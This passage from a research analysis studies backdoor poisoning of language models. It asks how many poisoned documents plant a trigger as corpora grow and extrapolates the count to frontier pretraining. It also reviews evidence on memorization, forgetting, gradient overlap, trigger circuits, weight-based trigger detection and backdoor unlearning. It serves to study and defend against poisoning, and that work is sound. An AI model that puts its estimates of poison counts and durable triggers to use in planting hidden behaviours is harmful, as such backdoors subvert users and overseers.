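For the standard 8B model, which trained on none of these texts, the same calculation gave scores between 0.46 and 0.55. The scores for a single copy are therefore within the noise. At 256 copies, about the number of documents in the poisoning experiment, detection is essentially perfect for both models, so this measure could only show an effect of dilution at lower counts.

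### When model and corpus grow together

Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text. On book passages, the 8B model scores as high with 16 copies as the 1B model does with 64, a reduction by a factor of 4. Interpolating in the other rows gives a factor of about 3 for biographies and 7 for test questions. The 8B model has 6.9 times as many parameters, so the exponent b in the power law from the width experiments, k* ∝ n^a / M^b, is between about 0.6 and 1.0 for memorized text. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also finds that the memorization rate rises with model size, almost linearly in its logarithm.

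Suppose the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the corpus, so that a is 1. With Chinchilla-optimal training, k* is then proportional to M^(1−b). Between 600M and 13B parameters, the number of copies needed would rise by a factor of about 3 at most, and might not rise at all. The final results of the main poisoning experiment do not rule out a 2.5-fold increase. Memorized text might therefore have looked almost as independent of corpus size as the backdoor did.

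The conflict is sharper at a fixed model size, where the half-data and double-data runs already ruled out a = 1 for the backdoor. But Hubble doesn't establish that a is 1 for memorized text. Wei and colleagues write that memorization depends on frequency relative to corpus size, but any positive a would make memorization weaker in the larger corpus. The curve for 500 billion tokens should match the curve for 100 billion after the number of copies is shifted by a factor of 5 if a is 1, or 2.2 if a is 0.5.

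The Hubble models are public, so anyone can measure this shift without training a model. They also allow a comparison between the 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens and the 8B model trained on 500 billion. These have about 83 and 60 tokens per parameter, so the corpus grows roughly in proportion to the model. If both models reach a given score with about the same number of copies, the near-constant number of documents isn't special to backdoors.

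### Other differences between the studies

The poisoned models trained on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, and the Hubble models on about 12 to 417. A high ratio can't fully explain the dilution in the Hubble models, because the 8B model already shows it between 12 and 60 tokens per parameter. The missing 600M run on 260 billion tokens, or more than 400 tokens per parameter, would test whether backdoors are diluted at a high ratio.

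Longer gaps between exposures don't explain the difference either, because the gaps in the poisoning experiments and in Hubble cover overlapping ranges. With 250 poisoned documents, one appeared about every 48 million tokens in the 600M model's training data and about every billion in the 13B model's. In Hubble, a text with 256 copies appeared about every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and every 2 billion in the larger.

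A more promising difference is what the model has to learn. Reciting a 1,000-character passage requires storing a long, specific sequence, while the backdoor only requires recognizing a trigger and switching to another kind of text. In Hubble, memorizing text mostly didn't teach models a general skill. Models trained on test questions with their answers did little or no better on unseen questions from the same tests. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles in closely matched pairs, they did worse on the partner of a memorized puzzle than on unrelated new ones.

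The biographies are an exception, since the models with insertions gave a higher probability than the standard models did even to biographies that were never inserted. This is presumably because all the biographies follow one template. One could compare that gain at 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. If it holds steady while recall of individual biographies weakens, then shared patterns and specific texts respond differently to dilution within the same models. The comparison would be weak evidence about small counts, though, because the models trained on the template far more than 250 times.

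The choice of measure also affects the result. For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, memorization was detectable from the loss at 4 copies, but from exact reproduction only at 16. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found exact reproduction too rare in 1B models for a stable comparison and measured partial overlap instead. A perplexity threshold for gibberish is yet another measure. A fair comparison would score both backdoors and passages by log-probability and by whether the model produces the text.

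### Density and frequency in the Pythia runs

Souly and colleagues also studied dilution over a much shorter stretch of training by resuming Pythia's training from the 71,000-batch checkpoint. In each poisoned sequence, the trigger appeared at a random position, followed by 300 tokens of German.

The researchers varied the share of poison within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came (every step, every second step or every fifth). They report overall poison fractions of 0.1% to 5%, but the listed settings multiply out to 2% to 50%, so the range is uncertain. At a given share, the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on so far, and the number of clean batches in between made little difference.

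Denser batches required more poisoned sequences in total, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison. But that number can't be constant either. Four updates were enough when the batches were entirely poison, but those batches contained 4,096 sequences, whereas the gibberish models began to break down after 100 to 190 documents spread thinly over training. The payloads and models differ, but packing more poison into each update seems to help, though less than spreading the same poison over separate updates.

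A direct test would be to train the same model with 1, 4, 16 or 64 poisoned documents per poisoned batch and measure k* for each. k* would stay the same if only the total number of poisoned documents mattered, but would rise in proportion to the number per batch if only the number of poisoned updates mattered.

The Pythia runs provide little evidence about dilution over a whole pretraining run. They lasted at most 300 steps, or about 600 million tokens, with no more than four clean batches between poisoned ones. In Hubble, a text repeated 256 times appeared about once every 190 updates in the smaller corpus and once every 930 in the larger.

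### Clean text between the poisoned documents and after them

An experimenter can add clean data between the poisoned documents or after the last one. Placing the documents at random tests almost only the effect of clean data between them. With 250 documents, an average of only 0.4% of training remains after the last one, so the backdoor has little time to fade.

Hubble's timing runs test the second. Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. Inserting the texts in the first quarter left no memorization in the final model, while inserting them in the last quarter produced more memorization than spreading them over the whole run. In intermediate checkpoints, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose until the insertions stopped and then decayed.

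The learning rate may have exaggerated the effect. It fell throughout training and was below a quarter of its peak by the last quarter of the run, so what the model memorized early was followed by larger updates as well as more clean text. Keeping the learning rate constant would remove this confound.

Forgetting could explain both the constant count and the constant fraction. Suppose that each poisoned document adds the same amount to a backdoor's strength, and that each contribution shrinks to 1/e, or 37%, of its size over τ tokens of further training. If the documents are spread evenly over n tokens,

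k* = K · (n/τ) / (1 − e^(−n/τ)),

where K is the count needed without forgetting. In a run much shorter than τ, the required count stays near K. In a much longer run it grows in proportion to n, so the attacker needs a constant fraction. With K = 100, this gives:

| Forgetting time (τ) | k* at 10 billion tokens | k* at 100 billion | k* at 500 billion | Strength left after 75 billion clean tokens |
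|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion tokens | 121 | 407 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 100 billion tokens | 105 | 158 | 503 | 47% |
| 1,000 billion tokens | 101 | 105 | 127 | 93% |

Hubble's first-quarter run resembles the top row, since training on 75 billion more tokens removed the memory. If model size made no difference, the limit of 2.5 on the growth of k* would require a τ of at least 110 billion for the gibberish backdoor.

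The Pythia backdoors don't fit such a long forgetting time. After the backdoors' success rate had reached almost 100%, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. With a τ of 110 billion tokens, the backdoors should have lost only about 3% of their strength, but the success rate fell visibly. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues had only three such decay curves and drew no conclusion about the cause. A short burst of poison may leave a backdoor that is easier to erase than one built up over a whole run.

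In the runs with fully poisoned batches, the poison also made the model respond somewhat to near-triggers. Clean training quickly removed most of that response, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. The response to near-triggers was weaker to begin with, so it would disappear first even if both faded at the same rate. The result therefore doesn't show that clean text erases the general part of a backdoor before the specific part.

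Forgetting may also slow down over time. If the effect of each document fades as t^(−p), with t the number of tokens since the model trained on it and p below 1, adding up the contributions gives

k* ∝ n^p.

The exponent for forgetting would then equal the exponent for dilution. Experimenters could measure p by training on clean text after the last poisoned document, then use p to predict how k* grows when they spread the poison over a longer run. If k* grew more slowly than predicted, later poisoned documents would probably be reinforcing what the model had learned from earlier ones.

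Four runs with the same poisoned documents and a constant learning rate would separate these effects:

| Total training | Where the poison appears | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion tokens | Throughout | Baseline |
| 64 billion tokens | Throughout | Clean text between poisoned documents |
| 64 billion tokens | First 16 billion | Clean text after the poison |
| 64 billion tokens | Last 16 billion | Clean text before the poison |

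The last run is needed because earlier clean training may affect backdoors and memorized text differently. In the Llama fine-tuning experiments, 20 poisoned examples planted a backdoor when they were placed at the beginning of training but not at the end, whereas Hubble's models retained text best when it was inserted late.

Under the memorization account, the backdoor should fade at the same rate as passages inserted at the same times. The low-interference account predicts that a backdoor with an unusual trigger will outlast the passages, because clean text hardly affects it. If spare capacity protects the backdoor, it should fade faster in a narrow model than in a wide one. The shortcut account is mainly about how quickly the model learns the trigger, so it predicts little about the third run.

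### Diluting three things in one corpus

The most decisive dilution experiment would put backdoors, memorized passages and general corruption into the same corpus and then add clean text. All three would share an architecture, optimizer and data order, so those factors could not explain a difference in how dilution affects them.

A model with 400 million parameters could train on 4 billion, 16 billion and 64 billion tokens, or 10, 40 and 160 tokens per parameter. Every corpus would contain the same inserted material:

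- **Triggered rules.** Each made-up trigger leads to a switch to its own language. The triggers have between 16 and 512 documents each, all different.
- **Passages.** These are randomly chosen stretches of held-out text, as long as the poisoned documents and repeated the same numbers of times. A further set never appears and serves as the control.
- **Untriggered corruption.** Random tokens without a trigger add up to 800 million tokens, which is 20% of the smallest corpus, 5% of the middle one and 1.25% of the largest.

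The triggered payload should not be gibberish, because the corruption would then show the payload without the trigger. Passages in different groups shouldn't share text. In one of Hubble's test sets, several questions began with the same sentence, and some were inserted while others weren't. The models then got more than half of the never-inserted questions right, compared with almost none for the standard models, so that set could not be used to measure dilution.

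Wei and colleagues found little interference between different kinds of inserted text. Three 1B models, each trained with only one kind, performed about as well on that kind as the model trained with all of them. But those insertions took up less than 0.1% of the corpus, so a share of 20% needs its own check. Repeating the smallest run without the corruption would show whether the corruption changes k* for the triggers or passages.

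Training one model at each corpus size would take about 1% of the compute of the original 13B run. Adding matching models without insertions and using three seeds would bring the total to about 6%.

#### The benchmark for corruption

For the corruption, the experiment measures how much quality the model loses on clean text. This loss is compared with the power law that Halder and colleagues found for it, Δ ≈ C · ε^a, where a is different from the dilution exponent above. If the amount of corruption is fixed, ε, the corrupted fraction of the corpus, falls as the corpus grows, so the loss should fall too.

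They also explain what exponent to expect. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. At the bottom of a smooth loss curve, a small move raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the distance, so the damage should grow as ε². But if training stops before the model reaches the best parameters for the test text, the curve still slopes and the damage can be proportional to ε. In their models, with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the exponents were not whole numbers. They hypothesize that this is because the loss is so flat in some directions that the model is still learning them when training ends.

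The noise experiments by Ru, Xie and colleagues imply an exponent near 1.2. By that estimate, the damage in the three corpora would be about 1%, 0.2% and 0.04%. The last figure would probably be too small to distinguish from the differences between seeds.

Longer training can also change C and a, so dilution alone doesn't isolate the effect of the fraction. Another run helps, with only 200 million tokens of corruption in the 4-billion-token corpus. This is the same 5% share as in the middle corpus but a quarter of the amount. Similar damage in both would mean that the damage depends on the fraction rather than the amount.

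Halder and colleagues may already have useful evidence, because they tested every poisoned model on both clean and poisoned text but used only the clean results in their scaling plots. The results on poisoned text could show whether the triggered behavior and the general damage follow different scaling laws in the same models. However, the poison fractions were so high that the backdoor may already be at full strength in every model.

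#### Reading the result

The corruption serves as a positive control. If its damage doesn't fall between the first two corpora, something is probably wrong with the experiment. The other two outcomes bear on the explanations:

| Documents needed per trigger | Copies needed per passage | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Rise | Backdoors differ from memorized text, as the shortcut and low-interference accounts predict |
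| Rise | Rise by a similar factor | Memorization fits, but so does general forgetting or a full network |
| Flat | Flat | Neither is diluted at this scale, so Hubble's result depends on something else, perhaps its larger corpora |
| Rise | Flat | Clean text opposes the trigger specifically, as low interference predicts for a trigger with many neighbors |

If both rise, repeating the runs with less weight decay would show how much of the increase comes from the optimizer, and repeating them with a wider model would show how much comes from limited capacity. If neither change makes much difference, the memorization explanation becomes more likely.

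Exact repetition could also explain the first outcome. Each trigger appears in many different documents, whereas the copies of each passage are identical, which might make the passages easier to dilute.

### One document 250 times or 250 documents once

To test the effect of repetition, experimenters can plant one backdoor with 250 different documents and another with 250 copies of a single document. A copied document repeats both its opening and its payload, so it is worth varying these separately:

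| Openings | German text after the trigger | What the model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The whole document by heart |
| Same | Different | This opening, or the trigger, leads to German |
| Different | Same | The trigger leads to one particular German text |
| Different | Different | The trigger leads to German |

The test prompts should include the repeated opening and new openings, each with and without the trigger. If the model switches to German after the repeated opening alone, it has learned to recognize the document and may not need the trigger.

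Hubble's paraphrase runs suggest that variety makes learned information easier to use in new settings. Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of each biography with the same number of different rewordings. They then gave the 8B model the original biography with one detail missing and asked it to pick that detail from a list of candidates. It was right 100% of the time after training on exact copies and 89% after training on rewordings. But when the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings did better for biographies with many repeats.

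Variety didn't always help. After training on reworded test questions, both the 1B and 8B models answered the original questions at chance level. The 1B model also couldn't generate personal details from the reworded biographies, though the 8B model could.

The experiment should use 1, 2, 10 and 250 different documents, repeated as needed to keep the total at 250, because the one-weight model predicts that most of the advantage of variety comes from the first few different documents.

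If memorization explains the backdoor, copies of one poisoned document should work at least as well as different poisoned documents, even after new openings. If the shortcut account is right, copies should work after the opening they share but often fail after new ones.

A further run can check whether such a failure comes from confusion between the opening and the trigger. The corpus would contain the 250 poisoned copies and 250 copies of the same opening without the trigger, followed by its original English continuation. Only the trigger would then distinguish the poisoned copies from the normal ones. If the backdoor starts to work after new openings, the poisoned copies had failed because the trigger's role was ambiguous, not because the model had only one document to learn from.

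The low-interference and spare-capacity accounts predict little difference between copies and distinct documents.

Running the copied and distinct versions at two corpus sizes would also help explain why Hubble and the poisoning experiment disagree. If k* rises with corpus size for copied documents but stays flat for distinct ones, repetition probably accounts for much of the disagreement. If k* stays flat for both while the number of copies needed to memorize a passage rises, the more likely cause is the difference between learning a rule and reciting a text.

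## Checking the explanations inside the trained model

Counting poisoned documents does not always distinguish between two explanations. For example, the shortcut account and the low-interference account both predict that k* stays flat when experimenters add trigger-free text. But they make different predictions about the inside of the model. If the trigger is a shortcut, it should produce one simple internal signal that is much the same in every context. If low interference is the reason, training on clean text should barely change the output after the trigger, whatever form the signal takes.

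| Account | Expected trace | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | A few poisoned documents account for the payload on each prompt | Influence of single documents | Every document matters about equally for every prompt |
| Shortcut feature | One direction or circuit produces the payload in all contexts | Activation differences and patching | Different contexts rely on different components |
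| Spare capacity | The backdoor uses units that clean text leaves idle | Pruning | The backdoor runs through busy units |
| Low interference | Poison and clean gradients hardly overlap | Cosine between average gradients | Clean gradients clearly oppose the poison, yet k* stays flat |

### The influence of single documents

Feldman's memorization score is near zero for each of 250 poisoned documents, so it can't show whether the model stored individual documents or learned a general rule. A better test is to measure how evenly the documents influence the model's response to each prompt. Their influence should be about equal if the model learned a general rule, but concentrated in a few documents, probably those that resemble the prompt, if it stored them individually.

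To measure this, experimenters could write 300 harmless poisoned documents and train many small models, each on a random 150 of them. If S(x) is the payload's log-probability gain on prompt x, the influence of document i is

infl(i, x) = (mean S(x) with document i) − (mean S(x) without it).

Suppose 150 documents together raise S by 9, and S varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If all documents contribute equally, each adds 0.06. With 100 models the standard error is 0.1, which is too large to detect an effect of that size. But a document that adds 1 to S on similar prompts would be easy to detect, because its effect would be ten standard errors. The number of poisoned documents should be close to k*, because well above k* no single document makes a difference.

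Estimating influence from one trained model takes far less compute, but the usual methods may fail on backdoors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data with 5% poisoned examples, then ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on triggered outputs. With seven methods based on parameter gradients, only 4% to 8% of the top 250 examples were poisoned, which is close to chance. When the harmful examples had no trigger, one of these methods had more than 90% correct in its top ten.

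The method that Li and colleagues propose compares internal representations instead, and more than 99% of the 250 documents it ranked highest were poisoned. It compares the model's state just before the output begins, along with the change that would make that output more likely. It should therefore pick out any document with the trigger and payload, whether the model stored the documents separately or learned one rule from all of them, so it doesn't test for memorization. A low score from a gradient method wouldn't count against memorization either.

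### Measuring gradient overlap

A gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Let g_p be the average gradient on poisoned documents and g_c the average on clean ones. Their overlap is the cosine similarity

c = (g_p · g_c) / (‖g_p‖ · ‖g_c‖).

A plain gradient step on clean text with learning rate η changes the poison loss by about −η · ‖g_p‖ · ‖g_c‖ · c. If c is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens it, and if it is zero, clean training leaves it alone. The measurement goes as follows:

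1. Take a checkpoint, a batch of about 1,000 poisoned documents that the model has not trained on, and an equally large clean batch.
2. On the poisoned documents, compute the loss only on the first few payload tokens. Otherwise, the ordinary text before the trigger and the long payload after it will dominate the gradient.
3. Average the gradients within each batch and calculate c, for the whole model and for each layer.
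4. Repeat with fresh batches to see how much c varies.
5. With an Adam-type optimizer, also replace −g_c with the parameter update that the optimizer would actually make, and reverse the sign of the result.

The best time to measure is while the backdoor is forming, for example when the attack success rate is between 10% and 90%, because g_p shrinks and is mostly noise once the model has learned the payload. Measuring on the clean twin at the same step shows the overlap before any poisoning.

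#### Orthogonality and linearity in image classifiers

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, made the measurements that Peinemann and colleagues cite on this point. They start from the observation that image classifiers learn a backdoor before the clean task. If clean training then moves the parameters from θ₁ to θ₂, the output on a triggered input x changes by about

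∇f(x) · (θ₂ − θ₁),

which is zero if the movement is perpendicular to the backdoor's gradient. In one test they trained on poisoned data for 10 passes and on clean data alone for 100 more, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

They calculated the angle between average gradients from batches of 1,024 images and treated angles of about 70° as perpendicular. The next table gives some of these angles and their cosines after 100 passes over CIFAR-10. The last column shows the attack's success after fine-pruning, a defense that removes units with little activity on clean data and then fine-tunes the network.

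| Trigger | Angle | Cosine | Attack success | Success after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 78.8° | 0.19 | 100% | 1.5% |
| Noise from a trained network (Lira) | 72.8° | 0.30 | 100% | 60% |
| Fence-like pattern | 72.2° | 0.31 | 99.7% | 79% |
| Instagram filter | 62.4° | 0.46 | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Reflection | 61.0° | 0.48 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Combination of ordinary features | 43.0° | 0.73 | 94% | 91% |

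These results support the low-interference account less than the word "orthogonality" suggests. All the cosines are positive, so if both gradients come from the training loss, a small training step on clean data would strengthen the backdoor rather than leave it unchanged. A smaller angle didn't prevent the backdoor either, because the attack still succeeded every time when Zhang and colleagues switched to a smoother activation function and the angle for the patch fell to 47°. They also took their early measurement after 10 passes, when every attack already worked at least 93% of the time, so the angles describe backdoors the network had already learned.

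#### Two reasons for a cosine near zero

Noise pushes the measured cosine towards zero. Each batch average is the true gradient plus random error, and errors from separate batches are unrelated. To correct for this, one can compute the cosine between two independent poisoned batches, c_pp, and between two independent clean batches, c_cc. The corrected overlap is then approximately

c / √(c_pp · c_cc).

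If c_pp is 0.04 and c_cc is 0.25, a true overlap of 0.30 would be measured as 0.03. When either reliability is close to zero, the batches are too small to estimate the overlap.

High dimension has a similar effect. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√d, which is 0.00004 for 600 million parameters. Real gradients concentrate on fewer directions, but they still tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. In Zhang and colleagues' networks with four, six and eight convolutional layers, the angle was 60°, 69° and 76°, and the patch worked at least 99% of the time in all three. Peinemann and colleagues give a lower bound on the chance that a random direction has a small cosine with all n data points. For 1,000 points and a cosine below 0.1, the bound is about 20% in 1,000 dimensions and nearly 100% in 10,000.

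A near-zero overlap in a large model could therefore be real without being specific to the trigger, so the useful comparison is between triggers in the same model. A trigger made of common words should have a more negative overlap than a made-up word, and the difference should predict k*.

It is also worth asking how small the overlap has to be. Suppose there are D clean documents for every poisoned one, and clean text consistently opposes the poison. To first order, the backdoor still grows if

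|c| < ‖g_p‖ / (D · ‖g_c‖).

In the 13B pretraining run, D was about a million. If the poison gradient is ten times as long as the clean one, |c| has to stay below 0.00001, which means an angle within 0.0006° of perpendicular. An angle of 70°, or even 89°, is far too imprecise to tell whether clean text would gradually remove a backdoor over a whole pretraining run. Continuing to train on clean text and recording how the payload's log-probability changes is a safer test. The cosine is more useful for finding which layers and kinds of text are responsible.

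### Directions and circuits

The shortcut account predicts that the trigger changes the model's activations in much the same way in every context. One can check this by averaging the change at each layer over many prompts,

TAC(t) = average of [h(x with trigger t) − h(x)],

where h is the model's internal vector at the last token. If the trigger has one compact direction, the changes on individual prompts should point close to this average. Adding the average to an untriggered prompt should then produce the payload, and removing it from a triggered prompt should prevent it.

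The best evidence on triggers learned in pretraining comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers built in harmless backdoors. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French, and three others to German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters using activation patching, which copies one component's activity from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one and measures how much more likely the payload becomes. For each language, the fake triggers were ten Latin phrases with the same number of tokens as the real one.

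They picked the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with the largest effect, then did the same for ordinary prompts in French or German. Three to six of the ten heads appeared in both sets, depending on the model and language. By chance, there would be almost no overlap. Information about the trigger formed earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

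Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor reuses existing language circuits instead of forming new ones. This is plausible for the payload, since these models could already write French. But both sets of heads come from prompts that lead to the same language, so some overlap is expected whatever mechanism produces that language. Also, switching off the shared heads clearly damaged German output but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

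Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Many heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The feed-forward block in the last of the 32 layers then does most of the conversion into French, accounting for 62% of the effect.

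In between, the signal seems to be represented separately from ordinary French. Classifiers that recognize French from the model's internal vectors labelled the triggered text as English through much of the middle and late layers, even though disrupting the last position in those layers removed the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues read this as a signal perpendicular to the natural French direction. The evidence for that is thin, because they trained each classifier on 30 sentence pairs in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many different directions would separate the examples equally well. They also found that the natural French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29.

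The most interesting result for the shortcut account is that the trigger still worked when its words were reordered. It worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, about 96% in four other orders, and 70% when reversed. Scrambling the tokens within and across words stopped it from working. The model apparently learned a simpler rule than matching the exact string, perhaps that all three words are present. That fits a preference for simple rules, though the training data presumably never showed the words in a different order followed by English.

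Image backdoors also look simple by Zhang and colleagues' second measure, linearity. They selected the 3% of units that respond most to poisoned images, added noise to the inputs, and tested how well a linear regression predicted the change in the outputs. The fit (R²) was 0.99 for the patch trigger and 0.47 in a clean network. High linearity was also not required for a backdoor to work, since the trigger that combined ordinary features worked with a score of only 0.68.

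### Idle units and changed weights

If a backdoor occupies spare capacity, pruning the units that are idle on clean text should remove it with little loss of accuracy. Fine-pruning removed the small patch backdoor and lowered accuracy on clean images by only about 2 points, but it failed on four of the 14 triggers that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. They suggest that pruning works best when the gradients are close to perpendicular. However, the angle was above 72° for two of the four failures, and the Instagram filter was easy to remove at 62°.

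Pruning has a more basic problem as a test of spare capacity. A unit that responds only to the trigger is inactive on clean data by definition, whether or not the network had spare capacity. Comparing the same units in the clean twin can avoid this problem. If the units that carry the backdoor contribute little in the twin, the poison probably used spare capacity. If they contribute to the twin's performance, the poison displaced something useful. Units are easiest to match early in training, before small differences in the data make the two networks diverge. The test also needs a control that prunes the same number of random units.

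The Gaperon results fit only a limited version of the account. The last feed-forward block handles both ordinary French and the trigger, so the part of the backdoor that produces the output isn't in idle units. Recognizing the trigger might still require idle units.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) reports the clearest trace of a backdoor in the weights. The models had 355 to 362 million parameters and learned to answer questions about capital cities. After a two-word trigger, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. About 260 training examples (12.5%) contained the trigger, and the models trained on each example six times.

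Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It takes the difference in weights, ΔW, between the suspect and a trusted reference and calculates for every token

σ(token) = average of ‖ΔW · x(token)‖,

where x(token) is the vector that normally represents that token at a given layer. It then compares each score with the scores for the same token in clean fine-tuned models. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Other phrases that shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers didn't mislead it.

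Training changed the early layers' response to one token far more than to others, which seems to fit the shortcut account, but Khilar shows that this trace is not how the backdoor works. Resetting all the scanned weights to their original values left attack success at 97%, and in one model that had lost its backdoor completely, the trigger still ranked first. No four consecutive layers were necessary for the backdoor, but resetting roughly the first eight together disabled it, so several layers seem to do the same job. One more pass of clean fine-tuning left attack success at 99%, as expected if interference is low, though one pass is a short test.

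### When removing one backdoor weakens another

Two studies from June 2026 suggest that different backdoors share mechanisms inside the model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, models from the Qwen and Llama families learned eight backdoors with different payloads, including switching language, switching to capital letters, adopting a positive or negative tone, and producing a fixed sentence. Each backdoor used about 500 poisoned samples. The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time with about 200 counterexamples.

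In the 8B Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two backdoors that changed capitalization also removed the French one. Control training without triggers had no such effect. In Gaperon, where both language backdoors came from pretraining, removing one removed the other. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, kept working after nearly all removals of other backdoors.

The researchers also measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component. The closer these changes were to those from removing a backdoor directly, the less of that backdoor survived. Average rank correlations were between 0.88 and 0.95 in Qwen and Llama, and 0.72 in the 8B Gaperon model. These figures probably overstate the evidence, because they pool many steps from the same training runs, and both the difference from direct removal and the amount of backdoor left tend to fall as a successful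 removal proceeds.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used the effect on purpose. They planted a backdoor with a known trigger and then removed it, which made an unknown backdoor much weaker. The backdoors made the model comply with requests it normally refuses, and each had 200 examples alongside 20,000 clean ones. In the middle and later layers, the average activation changes for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd words, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style. Iwahana and colleagues note that similar outputs may explain part of this similarity.

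A shared mechanism does not fit well with the memorization account. If the model had stored each poisoned document separately, 200 samples with a different trigger should not erase what it stored. The fixed sentences may have survived because they are closer to memorized text, but there could be other reasons.

The shortcut account gains some support, because a trigger that only has to activate mechanisms the model already has is easy to learn. But each trigger in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* was three uncommon words in the middle of ordinary text, so the model may have learned to ignore odd groups of words. Repeating the experiment with triggers of different lengths, positions and types would show how much of the effect is due to that.

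Sharing means that each additional backdoor uses less of the network's spare capacity, so the number that fits could be much higher than an estimate based on separate storage. It also makes it less likely that a lack of capacity sets k* for a single trigger.

The low-interference account is about clean text, so shared mechanisms between backdoors don't contradict it. But the result provides a positive control. Training the model to ignore the German trigger also erases the French backdoor, so the gradient for ignoring the German trigger should clearly oppose the gradient for the French backdoor. If the cosine between them also comes out near zero, the measurement is too insensitive to show that clean text doesn't interfere.

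### Controls and the gap in pretraining

Apart from the Gaperon studies, the language-model evidence here comes from models that learned their backdoors after pretraining, on data that was about 1% or more poison. In those models, a small set of recent updates contains the whole backdoor, and the original model is available for comparison. A model poisoned during pretraining has no clean original. Its poison may be spread over hundreds of billions of tokens, and later training can reorganize whatever it learned from the first poisoned documents. The Gaperon studies avoid the need for a clean original by comparing real triggers with fake ones in a single model. However, they examine finished backdoors and don't vary the number of poisoned documents, so they can't show which internal property made k* low.

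Every measurement must also be made on a clean twin, a model trained the same way but without the poisoned documents. Khilar found that the raw scores of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean models. In all three cases tested both ways, the scores identified the trigger only after they were adjusted for clean models. A second twin, trained on the same trigger followed by normal text, would separate the effect of an unfamiliar string from that of the backdoor.

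The other control is a harmless conditional rule that the model learned from ordinary data. Experimenters could search the corpus for strings that occur a few hundred times and are nearly always followed by a particular kind of text, such as a rare page header that precedes Spanish, then measure document influence, activation changes, idle units and gradient overlap for these rules too. Such rules are probably easy to find. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for natural counterparts to 20 types of planted backdoor and found them for most.

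If natural rules leave the same traces, the traces are typical of rare rules in general, not just poison. That wouldn't refute any of the accounts, since the same explanation could apply to both natural rules and poison. To find out which trace matters, experimenters could measure gradient overlap and the activity of idle units alongside the ease test on a clean model, and see which measure best predicts k*. About 20 triggers would be enough to detect a measure's correlation of 0.6 with k*.

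## What the results would say about frontier pretraining

The largest model in the 2025 pretraining experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. Developers train the most capable models, usually called frontier models, on tens of trillions, so applying the result to them means extrapolating by a factor of about 60 or more. Whether 250 documents would still be enough depends on which explanation is right and on things the experiment left out, such as data filtering and the training that follows pretraining.

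### Extrapolating the count

With model and data growing together, the final results limit the exponent of k* to at most 0.30. Going from 260 billion to 15 trillion tokens is a factor of 57.7, and

57.7^0.30 ≈ 3.4,

so 250 documents would become about 840. The next table does the same for other exponents. The value of 0.07 is the upper end of the range from the training curves with 500 documents, and an exponent of 1 means that the fraction decides.

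| Exponent | Count at 15 trillion tokens | Count at 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.07 | 330 | 350 |
| 0.30 | 840 | 1,040 |
| 1 | 14,400 | 28,800 |

At the average document length that Souly and colleagues used, 840 documents contain 1.4 million tokens, or about one in every 11 million pretraining tokens. The same results are also consistent with an exponent of −0.30, which would reduce 250 documents to about 74.

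The required count could exceed 840, because that figure assumes that one power law holds over the whole extrapolation. In the one-weight model, if one clean document in 2 million contains the trigger and the fixed penalty L is 120, the count is 123 in the experiment's smallest corpus and 250 in its largest, which fits the results. At 15 trillion tokens, or about 15 billion documents, it is 7,600. Forgetting could also make the count rise faster than the power law predicts. If model size makes no difference, the results allow each document's effect to fade over as few as 110 billion tokens, which would put the count at 15 trillion tokens at about 13,000. The training curves make both cases less likely, but model size also grows along those curves and could be hiding the rise.

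The estimate also assumes that model size grows with the data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 750 billion parameters. But developers also train much smaller models on that much text, such as the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention. For a fixed model size, the evidence only shows that the exponent is at most 0.66. With that exponent, 250 documents at the 7B model's 140 billion tokens could become about 5,500 at 15 trillion.

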